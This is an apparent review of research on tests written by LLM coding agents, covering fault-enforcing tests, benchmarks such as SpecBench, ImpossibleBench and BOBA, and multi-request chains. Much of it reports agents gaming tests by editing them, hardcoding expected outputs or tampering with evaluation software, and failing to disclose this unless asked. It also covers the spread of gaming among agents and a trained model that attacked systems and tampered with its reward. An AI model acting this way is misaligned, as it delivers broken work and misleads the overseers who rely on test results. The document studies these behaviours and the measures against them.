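A model that can see the code tends to treat it as a description of what the program should do. *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024) found that a model was worse at recognizing correct assertions (statements that fail a test if a condition is false) when the code was faulty. In one case, the model rejected an assertion because the method was "expected" to return −2, a value the model had taken from the code. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou and Papadakis, 2026) found that tests generated after faulty code detected 14% of faults, compared with about 25% for tests generated independently.

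Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, examined what such tests do to a project over time. They took 145 merged pull requests from three Python projects and planted small faults that the projects' own tests missed. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote tests for the changed lines, with up to six turns to get each one to pass on the faulty code. Finally, the researchers ran every test on both the faulty and the correct version:

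| Faulty code | Correct code | Effect of the test | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | Fails | Enforces the fault | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Fails | Passes | Reveals the fault | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Passes | Passes | Misses the fault | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Fails | Fails | Invalid | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

In one SciPy case, the planted fault reversed a check for a missing setting, so an ordinary call raised an error. The generated test required that error, so it would fail once somebody fixed the fault.

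The procedure favours tests that enforce faults. If a test fails on the faulty code, the model revises it to make it pass, and ordinary test generators discard it if it never does. This study retained the tests that revealed faults only because the researchers chose to keep them. When the researchers followed the fault-enforcing tests through later pull requests, 83% to 91% still enforced their faults at the end. Nearly all the others dropped out of the count because someone had rewritten the faulty code, not because the test had begun to catch the fault.

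These faults were small and artificial rather than misread requests, and Haiku 4.5 is a small model that worked mainly from the code. An agent that can see the request may do better, but it would also have written the code, so any misreading of the request would already be in its context.

### An experiment with more tests and fewer

*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the tests agents write during a task help them complete it. The researchers ran six models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, using a simple scaffold that left testing up to the model. Claude Opus 4.5 resolved 74.4% of the tasks and wrote new test files in 83% of them. GPT-5.2 resolved 71.8% and wrote new test files in only 0.6%.

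Many of these files were closer to scratch work than to lasting tests. Among the five models that wrote such files regularly, statements that print a value were three to nine times as common as assertions. Printing a price of 170 can't make a test fail, so the model has to catch a wrong price by reading the output.

The researchers then changed the prompts for four of the models, telling GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to write at least one new test file per task and the other two to write none.

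| Model | Instruction | Tasks that gained or lost tests | Tasks resolved | Input tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 64.4% gained | 359 → 359 | +9.0% | +19.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 37.0% gained | 371 → 366 | −3.7% | −1.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write none | 68.4% lost | 317 → 304 | −49.0% | −43.1% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write none | 75.2% lost | 300 → 291 | −32.9% | −14.0% |

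None of the differences in tasks resolved is statistically significant. GPT-5.2 gained 27 tasks and lost 27. Nine of each were tasks where it wrote no tests in either run, which shows how much results vary by chance.

The experiment makes a large benefit from writing tests unlikely, but it can't rule out a modest one. Both models that wrote fewer tests also resolved fewer tasks. For Kimi K2 Thinking, the rough 95% range for the change in the share of tasks resolved runs from a loss of 6.5 percentage points to a gain of 1.3. However, the model also used about half as many input tokens.

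Chen and colleagues counted only files with conventional test names, so a model could check its work with a one-off command and still count as writing no tests. They also measured success with SWE-bench's own tests, so an agent's test could prevent a regression that those tests miss without changing the score.

### What agents' pull requests contain

Unlike the scratch files in that experiment, which may never reach a shared codebase, tests in a pull request can stay there for years. *An Empirical Study of Tests in Agentic Pull Requests* (Haque, Ingale and Csallner, 2026) found that the share of agents' pull requests that touched a test file rose from 31% in January 2025 to 52% in July. Much of the rise came from a change in the mix of agents. The January data covered only Devin, whose rate was still only 34% in July. That month, Codex made most of the pull requests and included tests in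 58% of them.

People don't always include tests either. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) compared 114,134 merged pull requests from 391 Java projects. Those with signs of an agent's involvement changed tests 60.1% of the time, and the others 59.4%. But for changes of the same size in the same project, the odds of changing tests were 1.65 times as high when an agent was involved. Pull requests involving agents added tests more often but modified or deleted existing ones less often.

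A test file that an agent changes may check very little. Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026), in *All Smoke, No Alarm*, searched 86,156 test-file patches from agents' pull requests for signs of an explicit check. They found no such check, or only a weak one, in 80.2% of the patches. A weak check might test only that a result exists.

That figure probably overstates the problem, because a program classified the patches by matching text patterns in the added lines. For example, if an agent adds an order to a test that already checks prices, the program counts the patch as having no check because the assertion isn't in the added lines. The patterns can also miss a project's own checking functions. Even a test with no assertion fails if the code crashes.

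The classification also counts a patch as weak if it checks only whether results are true or false. That can be a complete check for a function that returns only true or false. *TestEvo-Bench* (Wang, Wang and Nie, 2026), a benchmark for keeping tests up to date with code, includes an example. A developer changed a function to find the expression `eval(...)` anywhere in a text, instead of only when it was the whole text. The new test asserts that the function returns true for two texts and false for a third. It tests the change well, but Banik and colleagues' rules would class it as weak.

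The measure can also overrate tests, because it counts any comparison with an expected value as strong, even if the value is wrong. It would count the test that expects 170 as strong.

In newly created files, where the patch shows every assertion, the share with strong checks ranged from 18% for Codex to 67% for Claude Code. Codex made 65% of the pull requests in the data, so the overall figure mostly reflects that agent as it was before August 2025. The study also had no human comparison. Milanese and colleagues, whose data run to April 2026, found that tests added with an agent's help were more likely to contain a check than those added without one.

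Some of the tests that agents write never run the code the agents changed. In *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026) ran projects' test suites with and without the agents' test changes. Among merged pull requests that changed both code and tests, the agents' tests increased coverage of the new code in only 35.9% of the Java cases and 22.5% of the Python ones. In Java, the existing tests often already covered every new line. In Python, most of the pull requests without a gain had added tests that ran other code. Error handling was especially neglected. In Python, 81% of error-handling lines were not run by any test.

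### Boundary values and flaky tests

Agents seem good at choosing edge-case inputs. In *Beyond Test Presence*, Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues (2026) found that 27.7% of agents' test files used zero as an input, compared with 11.2% of people's. Agents' files also contained almost twice as many kinds of boundary value on average (0.62 compared with 0.32).

The comparison with people is shaky because the analysis program could not recognize pytest-style assertions, which many Python projects use, and missed boundary values stored in variables. It also reported that neither group ever tested a negative number. That is almost certainly an error, because Python's parser represents −1 as a minus sign applied to 1, while the program looked for −1 as a single value.

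Jhanglani and colleagues also found more warning signs of flaky tests in agents' files, with 0.41 per file compared with 0.30. These signs include random numbers, the current time and access to files. A test with these signs isn't necessarily flaky, since it can open a file and still give the same result every time. The researchers describe a plan to run suspect tests 100 times each but report no results, so the study doesn't show how many agent-written tests are flaky.

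An agent can miss flakiness in its own tests because it may stop running them once they pass. A test that fails at random once in 20 runs will usually pass when the agent submits it. If a project accumulates 50 such tests and they fail independently, 92% of full runs will contain at least one false failure. The next agent may then change correct code to try to fix the failure. Fixing the random seed and the clock removes common causes of flakiness, and repeated runs on unchanged code can expose tests that are flaky for other reasons.

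### What these tests are good for

Even a test with no expected result can catch a crash. Reproducing a reported bug is useful too, because the report often supplies the input and describes the wrong result, so the agent has less to guess. Chen and colleagues looked for tasks where tests might have made a difference, and found eight that one model solved only after gaining tests and that another model failed after losing them. Most were small bugs that were clearly reproducible. But tasks that models solve only some of the time could land in both groups by chance, so the overlap only suggests that tests helped.

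A test that adds nothing when an agent writes it may still catch mistakes in later changes. If the members' price should be 170, the shop's new test will fail when another agent accidentally removes the discount. SWE-bench can't measure this benefit, because each task ends after one change.

That protection lasts only if someone keeps the tests up to date. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?*, gave agents 314 code changes and asked them to update the tests. The agents were much better at finding tests that now failed than stale tests, which still passed but did not properly check the new behaviour. On a score that penalises both missed tests and false alarms, they averaged about 60% for failing tests and 36% for stale ones. One change altered where an HTML tool put line breaks, but an existing test still passed because it removed all line breaks before comparing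 the output.

### Checking the test against the old code

Running a new test on the old code shows whether the test detects the change. TestEvo-Bench requires tests for new behaviour to fail on the old code and pass on the new code. On average, 77.5% of the best agents' tests did this, while 19.9% passed on both versions and so did not detect the change.

For the shop, the two runs would give:

| Test | Old code | New code | What the results suggest |
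|---|---|---|---|
| A member's order of 200 costs 170 | Fails | Passes | The test depends on the new feature |
| A non-member's order of 200 costs 180 | Passes | Passes | This behaviour has survived |
| A non-member's order of 100 costs 90 | Passes | Fails | The change caused a regression |
| A non-member's order of 100 costs 100 | Fails | Passes | The price changed, though nobody asked for that |

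The last test enforces the regression, yet it has the same pattern of results as a good test for a new feature. Charoosaei and colleagues found the same problem in fault-enforcing tests. In 99.8% of the cases they could compare, the test accepted behaviour that had not existed before the pull request. Someone therefore has to decide which results the change was supposed to alter.

The reason for the failure also matters. The old `price` function doesn't accept a `member` input, so a test that uses one would fail whether it expected 170, 171 or 5. Adding the input without the discount and rerunning the test would be more informative. The test should then fail because the function returns 180.

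Even that doesn't show whether 170 is correct. Writing the test before the code keeps the agent from copying its own output, but the agent can still misread the request. In the TDAD trial, test-first instructions alone did not help. The expected price has to come from someone who knows what the shop intended, so the agent could ask before it starts how much a member should pay for an order of 200.

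## Passing the tests without doing the task

Suppose the shop confirms that a member's order of 200 should cost 171 and adds a test for it, which the agent can read. The agent's code still takes 15% off and returns 170, so the test fails. The agent could make it pass in several ways:

| What the agent does | Member's order of 50 | Order of 200 | Order of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes 5% off every member's price, after any other discount | 47.50 | 171 | 342 |
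| Does the same, but only for orders of at least 100 | 50 | 171 | 342 |
| Keeps the old calculation and adds 1 to every member's price | 48.50 | 171 | 341 |
| Keeps the old calculation but returns 171 for an order of 200 | 47.50 | 171 | 340 |
| Changes the test to expect 170 | 47.50 | 170 | 340 |

Only the first change is right for every order. An agent that limits the members' discount to large orders has probably misread the request, and its solution is honest but fails to generalise beyond the tests. Code that adds 1 is shaped around the visible test, since nothing in the request suggests adding 1. Storing the expected answer or altering the test is test gaming, which means making tests pass without doing the task. Many papers call this reward hacking.

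Gaming is hard to distinguish from an honest mistake because code doesn't show why the agent wrote it. An agent that adds 1 to make a test pass might sincerely hold a mistaken theory about rounding. Researchers therefore look for other signs of gaming, such as a broken instruction or a special case that no reading of the request could justify. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) also counts some correct patches as gaming, for instance if the agent copied the fix from the original pull request instead of debugging the program.

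### SpecBench's visible and hidden tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how much visible tests overstate an agent's work. In each of its 30 tasks, an agent must build a program from a written specification. The reference versions of these programs range from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines.

The agent can run an average of 59 visible tests per task, which check features one at a time. An average of 93 hidden tests combine the features. For a database, the visible tests check separately that it can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups, while a hidden test might require all three in one query. The specification says that users will combine features, and the reference version passes both sets of tests. The measure is

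```
gap = visible pass rate - hidden pass rate
```

The researchers tested Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode, an open-source agent that they ran with several other models. Nearly all the visible scores were close to 100%, but the hidden scores varied widely. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, had an average gap of 43 to 48 percentage points between the two. Weaker models generally had larger gaps.

The gap also grows with the size of the program. Its 90th percentile, the value that one run in ten exceeds, rises by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference version. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. But length accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). A long program made of separate parts can be easier than a short one whose features affect each other.

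The agents worked in an outer loop that repeatedly prompted them for improvements and, under two of the three strategies, favoured versions with high visible scores. As the search continued, the typical gap stayed above zero and the worst gaps often grew.

In one run on the C compiler task, Codex wrote a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Another version was a 2,900-line table of stored outputs for the visible test programs. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the loop selected it for its visible score. A single attempt at gaming the tests can therefore determine the final result of a long search.

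### How much of the gap is gaming?

Zhao and colleagues go too far in calling the whole gap reward hacking, because tests that combine features are harder to pass than tests of single features, even for an honest programmer. If each feature works 97% of the time and a hidden test needs three of them, independent faults alone would reduce the pass rate to about 91%. Features that have to share data can fail more often than that when combined.

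The researchers' own inspection supports this objection. They found that deliberate exploits were rare and that most failures came from features that did not work together or from missed edge cases. On the database task, agents often wrote separate code for joining and grouping, so grouping could not find the columns that a join had added. One such program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues say this was not deliberate.

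They also added visible tests that combined features. On the database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, which suggests the agent could do the work once it had the right feedback. On the C compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points, and on several others it barely changed. On those tasks, the agent seems more likely to have struggled with the programming than to have preferred shortcuts.

The clearest evidence that a gap between visible and hidden test scores can arise without gaming is a compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision. It passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Gaming the visible tests can't explain this 14.5-point gap, because the compiler was developed with a different test suite. Nearly all the failures involved invalid programs that a compiler should reject, such as one that passes too many arguments to a function. The other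 suite had not checked whether the compiler rejected such programs.

The gap is therefore a good measure of how much a passing visible suite can mislead a user, but not of how often agents game tests. Whether an agent is gaming the tests matters because more varied tests can help an honest agent find its mistakes, but one that games tests may just fit its code to the new ones.

### Tasks that no honest solution can pass

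*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) isolates test gaming by making the tests contradict the specification. In the shop example, the request would still be for 10% off, but a test would require a non-member's order of 200 to cost 185 instead of 180. Another version would keep the correct test and add the incorrect one, so the tests would also contradict each other.

The researchers altered tests in this way for 103 problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of short programming problems, and 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They told the agent that the specification took priority and that it must not change the tests, so any pass is illegitimate, whatever the agent's reason. For the SWE-bench tasks, they also checked that neither the human fix nor the unchanged code could pass the altered tests.

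GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered result and 54% of those with contradictory tests, but only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench problems with one altered result. Claude models mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods, including writing code that recognized the test. Agents gamed the easier SWE-bench tasks more often than the harder ones, so lack of skill was not the main cause.

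Some passes may occur because the model is confused about whether to trust the instructions or the test. In one Django task, Claude Opus 4.1 was told to stop using outdated setting names, but the altered test required the outdated name to take priority. The model followed the test and gave backward compatibility as its reason. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether it had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task.

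For newer models, Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, reports rates on the LiveCodeBench problems:

| Model | Passed with one altered result | Passed with contradictory tests | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 39 of 90 (43%) | 0 of 90 | 21.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 of 90 (5.6%) | 0 of 90 | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 of 60 (3.3%) | 0 of 60 | 1.7% |

The overall rates understate how often Sonnet gamed a test when it could, because it always did so by writing a special case for the altered test, and a single special case can't satisfy two contradictory tests. Sonnet's rate is far above that of Haiku, the smallest of the three models, so gaming does not simply rise or fall with a model's strength.

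In 16 of the 55 gamed solutions that Ghosh analysed, the agent wrote the special case into its first version, before it had run any tests or seen one fail. It had read the tests and noticed the contradiction.

Other evaluations find gaming in recent models. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, detected a higher rate of gaming in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. METR also estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, the estimate for this model ranges from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counts the gaming attempts. *CheatBench* (2026), which covers coding and other work, found that current agents are still highly prone to cheating.

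None of these rates measures how often agents game tests in everyday work. An impossible test gives an agent an unusually strong reason to game it, and most real tests can be passed honestly.

### How gaming spreads among agents

Agents increasingly work in teams and read each other's code. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) examined what happens when one of them games a test. Its 17 experiments, reported in November, used ImpossibleBench problems and 20,111 agents, most of them running GPT-5.6 Luna. The instructions forbade special cases and allowed agents to abort and explain why.

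Among agents working alone, 7% gamed the faulty test. Agents in teams could open a shared record of their teammates' code from the previous round, labelled "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% of team agents gamed the test. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence telling agents that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted. When agents working alone received that sentence, 30 of 68 gamed the test. Among team agents with an empty record and without the sentence, 4 of 68 did.

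When the record contained an accepted example of gaming, 94% of the agents that saw it also gamed the test, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting the example reduced gaming but did not stop it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 gamed solutions, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still gamed the test. In another, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered the gaming rate from 96% to 68%.

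Vaid argues that the label acts as permission. Showing agents a method that works also seems to matter, because 74 of 84 agents still copied the example when Vaid removed only the labels from the record. Hiding a rejected solution may therefore be safer than marking it as rejected, though Vaid did not test this.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one agent that always gamed the test. The share of gaming agents rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. It was 44% among agents with a gaming neighbour and 2% among the rest. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share reached only 12%. Warnings worked much less well when a gamed solution was labelled as accepted in the record. After a warning, 82% of agents shown an example with that label gamed the test, compared with 20% when the example had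 no label.

Agents sometimes carried the habit over to another problem. In one experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted example gamed the next problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap narrowed to 39% versus 32%. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents gamed the second problem.

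Not every model copied the gaming. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted example of gaming. But Vaid cites an experiment by Hu and colleagues in which the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied gaming far more often than GPT-5.5, so the result may not hold for other Claude models or settings. Every problem had a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first example in most of the experiments, so they show that gaming can spread quickly once it starts, but not how often it starts in real teams.

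### How training on test results teaches gaming

Developers train coding agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, and training makes the behaviour in successful attempts more likely. If passing the tests is the only measure of success, an attempt that games the tests gets the same reward as one that does the task.

Suppose a model takes a shortcut in 5% of its attempts, and shortcuts pass the tests 90% of the time while honest attempts pass 50% of the time. Shortcuts then make up 8.7% of the passes. If each round of training gives the model's next attempts the same mix as its previous passes, about half of its attempts will be shortcuts after five rounds. Real training is more complicated, but shortcuts still become more common whenever they pass more often than honest attempts.

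The Qwen Team looked for such behaviour while training its own model on tasks like those in SWE-bench. It had already removed later fixes from the repositories' histories and turned off network access where tasks did not need it. These are some of the behaviours that it found:

| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 100% | 60.0% |
| Retrieved a copy of the solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
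| Looked up a fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Fitted the code to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Altered tests | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| Tampered with the evaluation software | 8.3% | 41.5% |

Retrieving solutions was most clearly associated with reward. Runs in which agents altered tests had a low pass rate, but that doesn't prove altering tests was useless, because agents may have tried it mainly on tasks they could not solve.

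The team then added a monitor that checked each attempt's commands, edits and network use, and reduced the reward for suspicious behaviour. An AI reviewer regularly examined new attempts so that the team could add shortcuts the monitor had missed. Averaged over three versions of SWE-bench, the results were:

| | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without a detected shortcut | 40.22% | 60.53% |
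| Passed with a detected shortcut | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| All passes | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The ordinary test score fell by nearly eight points, while the share of clean passes rose by 20 points. A developer who looked only at test scores would have preferred the worse model. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the same kind of monitor guided the training and judged the result, so any pass that used a shortcut the monitor could not detect was counted as clean.

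Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, show that a model can learn to game tests even after being trained not to. They trained gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, in coding environments that made gaming possible. Its rate of gaming on the impossible LiveCodeBench problems rose from 3% to 38%. Versions that had first learned a set of rules, including one never to game an evaluation, still learned to game the tests. Continuing to reward the model for following the rules did not reduce the gaming.

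Larger models can learn more than a coding trick. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* describes a model the size of Claude Opus that Anthropic trained on 80 environments it knew could be gamed. In simulations, the model carried out unauthorized cyberattacks and tampered with its own reward, yet behaved well when there was no obvious grader. Both experiments deliberately used flawed environments, so they show what such training can do but not how often ordinary development produces the same behavior.

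### Measures that reduce gaming

Clear instructions can greatly reduce gaming of the tests. Zhong and colleagues compared four prompts on LiveCodeBench problems with contradictory tests. All four told the agent not to modify the tests, and the strictest also told it to stop if a test was wrong, explain the fault and not shape the code to pass it. Under the strictest prompt, GPT-5's gaming rate fell from 92% to 1%. Some of the gaming under looser prompts may have been an attempt to obey them, since the loosest told the agent both to follow the specification and to pass every test. Stricter wording helped much less on the SWE-bench tasks, which are closer to work on real projects, lowering GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54%.

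Ghosh found that a single sentence could help. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gamed 22 of 60 problems with its usual prompt:

| Added sentence | Problems gamed |
|---|---|
| None | 22 of 60 |
| An AI reviewer will check the transcript for cheating | 8 |
| A person will review the work | 6 |
| The session is recorded | 6 |
| Do not special-case tests | 1 |

The sentences had no measurable effect on how many unaltered problems Sonnet solved, but Ghosh used only 30 such problems and could have missed a small drop. The plain rule did best and mentioned no observer, so the threat of detection can't fully explain the results.

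An agent that is allowed to report a faulty test can finish without gaming it. When Zhong and colleagues let agents stop and flag a task for a person, the rate at which GPT-5 gamed contradictory tests on SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and the rate for OpenAI's o3 fell from 49% to 12%. The option helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less. Vaid's agents also had a clear rule and permission to stop, yet most of them gamed the test after seeing an example of gaming that had been accepted. Neither measure is therefore reliable when the agent sees examples that contradict it.

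Making tests read-only helped most with Claude Opus 4.1, which usually gamed tasks by editing tests, but it can't stop an agent from writing code that recognizes a test. Hiding the tests cut gaming almost to zero, but agents then solved fewer ordinary tasks because they lost feedback. Limiting attempts involves a similar trade-off. Allowing several submissions raised the average pass rate on ordinary tasks from 80% to 83%, and the rate of gaming on tasks with contradictory tests from 33% to 38%.

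A team can also ask the agent what it did. In Ghosh's experiments, agents asked for a final report disclosed the special case in all 55 gamed solutions. When they weren't asked, Sonnet and Opus mentioned it in none of their 52 gamed solutions. But the UK AI Security Institute found that models did not consistently admit attempted cheating when asked, and that they described it as wrong less than half the time. An admission is therefore useful evidence, but a report without one doesn't show that the agent did the task.

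## How unnoticed mistakes carry over from one request to the next

Suppose nobody notices that an order of exactly 100 has lost its discount, and the shop then asks for free delivery on every order that qualifies for the 10% discount. A new agent looks up the rule in `price`, finds `total > 100` and copies it into the delivery code. A customer whose order totals exactly 100 now pays 10 too much, plus a delivery charge. Whoever corrects `price` later will also have to find the copy in the delivery code.

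Later requests can also build on a silent miss, which is a request the agent reports as complete even though hidden tests show it isn't. SWE-bench tasks end after one change, so they can't measure how a silent miss affects later requests.

### Twenty requests in a row

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, which Alejandro Cuadron and Arpit Gupta of Amazon published in November 2026, follows agents through longer sequences of requests. The researchers cut the histories of 140 Python projects into 280 chains of 20 requests. Each request covers a run of consecutive changes by the project's developers and their fail-to-pass tests. A language model turned those tests into a written specification without seeing the developers' code. The requests are fairly small, with a median of 73 lines changed in the developers' version.

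An agent receives the 20 specifications in order, each in a fresh conversation, and works on the code left from the previous request. It can run the project's visible tests and write its own. Nobody tells it that it is working on a chain or whether its last submission was right. After each submission, a separate program runs the hidden tests for every request so far, and the chain continues regardless of the result.

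A chain counts as complete if the final code passes the hidden tests for all 20 requests and the project's original tests. Ten models made eight attempts at each chain:

| Model | Chains completed | Completed with no failure on the way | Attempts with a regression | Requests completed (first attempt) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | 55.8% | 22.9% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61.6% | 50.5% | 28.1% | 80.8% |
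| GPT-6 Astra | 53.2% | 38.7% | 35.1% | 75.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 51.5% | 38.2% | 40.5% | 73.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.2% | 39.8% | 30.1% | 73.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 51.1% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 73.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.3% | 37.6% | 37.8% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.2% | 33.3% | 42.2% | 71.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 33.7% | 42.8% | 68.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.2% | 27.5% | 42.4% | 66.2% |

On average, the models completed 51% of chains, and about 40% without a single failure on the way.

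### From 95% of requests to half of the chains

When all the earlier requests work, these models complete the next one about 95% of the time. Inside a chain, the figure falls to between 66% and 84%, mainly because of how the benchmark counts. A request is complete only if its own tests pass, it breaks nothing, and no test from an earlier request is still failing. One uncorrected mistake can therefore make every later request count as incomplete. The first attempts contained 55,545 requests:

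| State of the code after the request | Share of requests |
|---|---|
| Everything passes | 73.0% |
| Something new fails | 5.2% |
| Only an older failure remains | 18.3% |
| An older failure remains and something new fails | 3.4% |

Agents made a new mistake in only 8.6% of requests, ranging from 4.2% for Opus 5.5 to 12.6% for Opus 4.8.

Small rates like these compound. Let *h* be the chance that a request causes the first failure in a chain that has had none so far. If *h* stays the same throughout, then

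```
share of chains with no failure = (1 - h)^20
```

With *h* at 5%, only 36% of chains get through 20 requests without a failure. At 3% the share is 54%, and at 1% it is 82%. For the share to reach 90%, *h* would have to be about 0.5%, or one failure in 200 requests. The models' actual rates were about 3% to 6%, and the formula predicts each model's share of flawless first attempts to within three percentage points.

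Failures still depend on the chain and the request. All ten models completed 46 of the chains on their first attempt and none completed 44 others, whereas independent failures would produce fewer than one chain of either kind. When two models both failed in a chain, their first failures came at the same request 45% of the time. Later requests also seem to be somewhat harder. For every model, *h* was at least as high in the last five requests as in the first five, even though it should fall along the chain as harder chains drop out early and leave the easier ones.

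More chains end up complete than are flawless, because later work sometimes repairs an earlier failure. In the first attempts, this happened in 360 of the 1,697 chains that had an earlier failure. Most failures last, and checking only the latest request doesn't reveal them. The models passed request 20's own tests in 84% to 94% of the chains that reached it, but 29% to 55% of those chains still failed an older test.

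### Breaking features that the agent built itself

Between 23% and 43% of attempts contained at least one regression. A regression occurred in 44% of the chains' first failures. In most of these cases the new request's own tests all passed, so checking only the new feature would not have caught the regression.

The agents mostly broke behaviour they had built themselves, in earlier conversations they could no longer see. In 624 (85%) of the 731 first failures that included a regression, the agent broke a test from an earlier request in the same chain, typically about three requests back.

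For example, in cleo, a library for building command-line programs, request 8 added three decorators, which are labels that a programmer writes above a function. Any one of them registered the function as a command. Request 9 asked for the decorators to work together on one function, with the `command` decorator completing the registration. GPT-5.6 checked the project's history for older behaviour to preserve, found that the decorators were new, and concluded that there was none. It then rewrote two of them so that they no longer registered anything when used alone, and two tests from request 8 failed. The specification for request 9 didn't mention decorators used alone, and half of all graded attempts at this request failed, so the wording may be partly to blame.

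Claude Fable 5 reversed a requested change to lkml, a library for reading and writing data models, because two tests were out of date. Request 2 had changed the format in which the library wrote names, but two of the project's visible tests still checked for a colon after each name. Two requests later, Fable 5 saw those tests fail while adding an unrelated feature. It confirmed that they had failed before its edit, then put the colon back "so all tests pass", which broke the work done for requests 2 and 3. The other nine models left the format alone on their first attempts.

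A real project would normally have updated those two tests along with the code. BOBA-Bench keeps the developers' new tests hidden, so the project doesn't gain the regression tests it would normally accumulate. Agents are also told not to modify tests. In a side experiment, the researchers left the tests for earlier requests in the repository. GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 then completed the next request 4 to 5 percentage points more often, which would remove more than half of their remaining failures. Some of the gain came from names and conventions that the tests revealed. The researchers don't report results for whole chains with those tests in place, but a team that keeps good tests for each finished request should expect fewer regressions than the table shows.

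### Who wrote the code, and whether it works

Agents might fail in long chains of requests because their code is hard to build on, even when it works. To test this, Cuadron and Gupta gave each model the same request on two versions of a project. In one, the developers had written the code for all the earlier requests. In the other, the model had written it, retrying until every request passed.

Across eleven models, success on the model's own code averaged only one point lower than on the developers' code, ranging from 3.6 points lower to 0.8 points higher. The gap was statistically clear for only three models. The comparison covers only the parts of a sequence of requests that a model could reach with every earlier request working, so it probably leaves out some of the hardest parts. It also measures only whether the next request succeeds, not whether the code stays well structured.

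Next, the researchers took requests that had failed their hidden tests although the agent had submitted them as complete, and let the agent carry on. They counted how often the next request then failed its own tests, ignoring any failures it had inherited:

| Model | After a request that passed | After a silent miss | Same requests on the developers' code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.8% | 21.8% | 13.1% |
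| GPT-6 Astra | 4.3% | 28.5% | 13.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 9.6% | 25.0% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.9% | 30.4% | not tested |
| GLM-5.2 | 11.9% | 29.3% | not tested |

The failure rate rose by an average of 18 percentage points after a silent miss, partly because hard requests tend to follow one another. The last column controls for this by comparing identical requests. On these, the models failed 9 to 19 points more often with the faulty code than with the developers' code. For Fable 5, the 95% interval for this difference is −2 to +20 points, so its result alone doesn't establish that the faulty code raised its failure rate.

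The gap was still 14 to 26 points when the next request didn't touch the failed request's code, though the estimates are rough, so the harm doesn't come only from new features calling broken functions. A repository where an agent has missed one thing may well contain other faults that the tests don't cover. Starting a fresh conversation on the same faulty code did not help.

The gaps were larger in two other benchmarks. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) followed ten agents as they extended a single feature over 2 to 10 stages in one continuous session. Its 73 human-reviewed tasks cover four programming languages. The agents completed the first stage in 62.7% of runs but the whole feature in only 28.5%. They passed the new tests for a stage 70.2% of the time if they had passed the previous stage, and 22.6% of the time if they had not. The gap was nearly as large, 72.6% to 29.0%,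 when comparing runs at the same stage of the same task, so the difficulty of the stage explains little of it. But weaker agents fail more often at both the previous stage and the current one, which could account for some of the rest.

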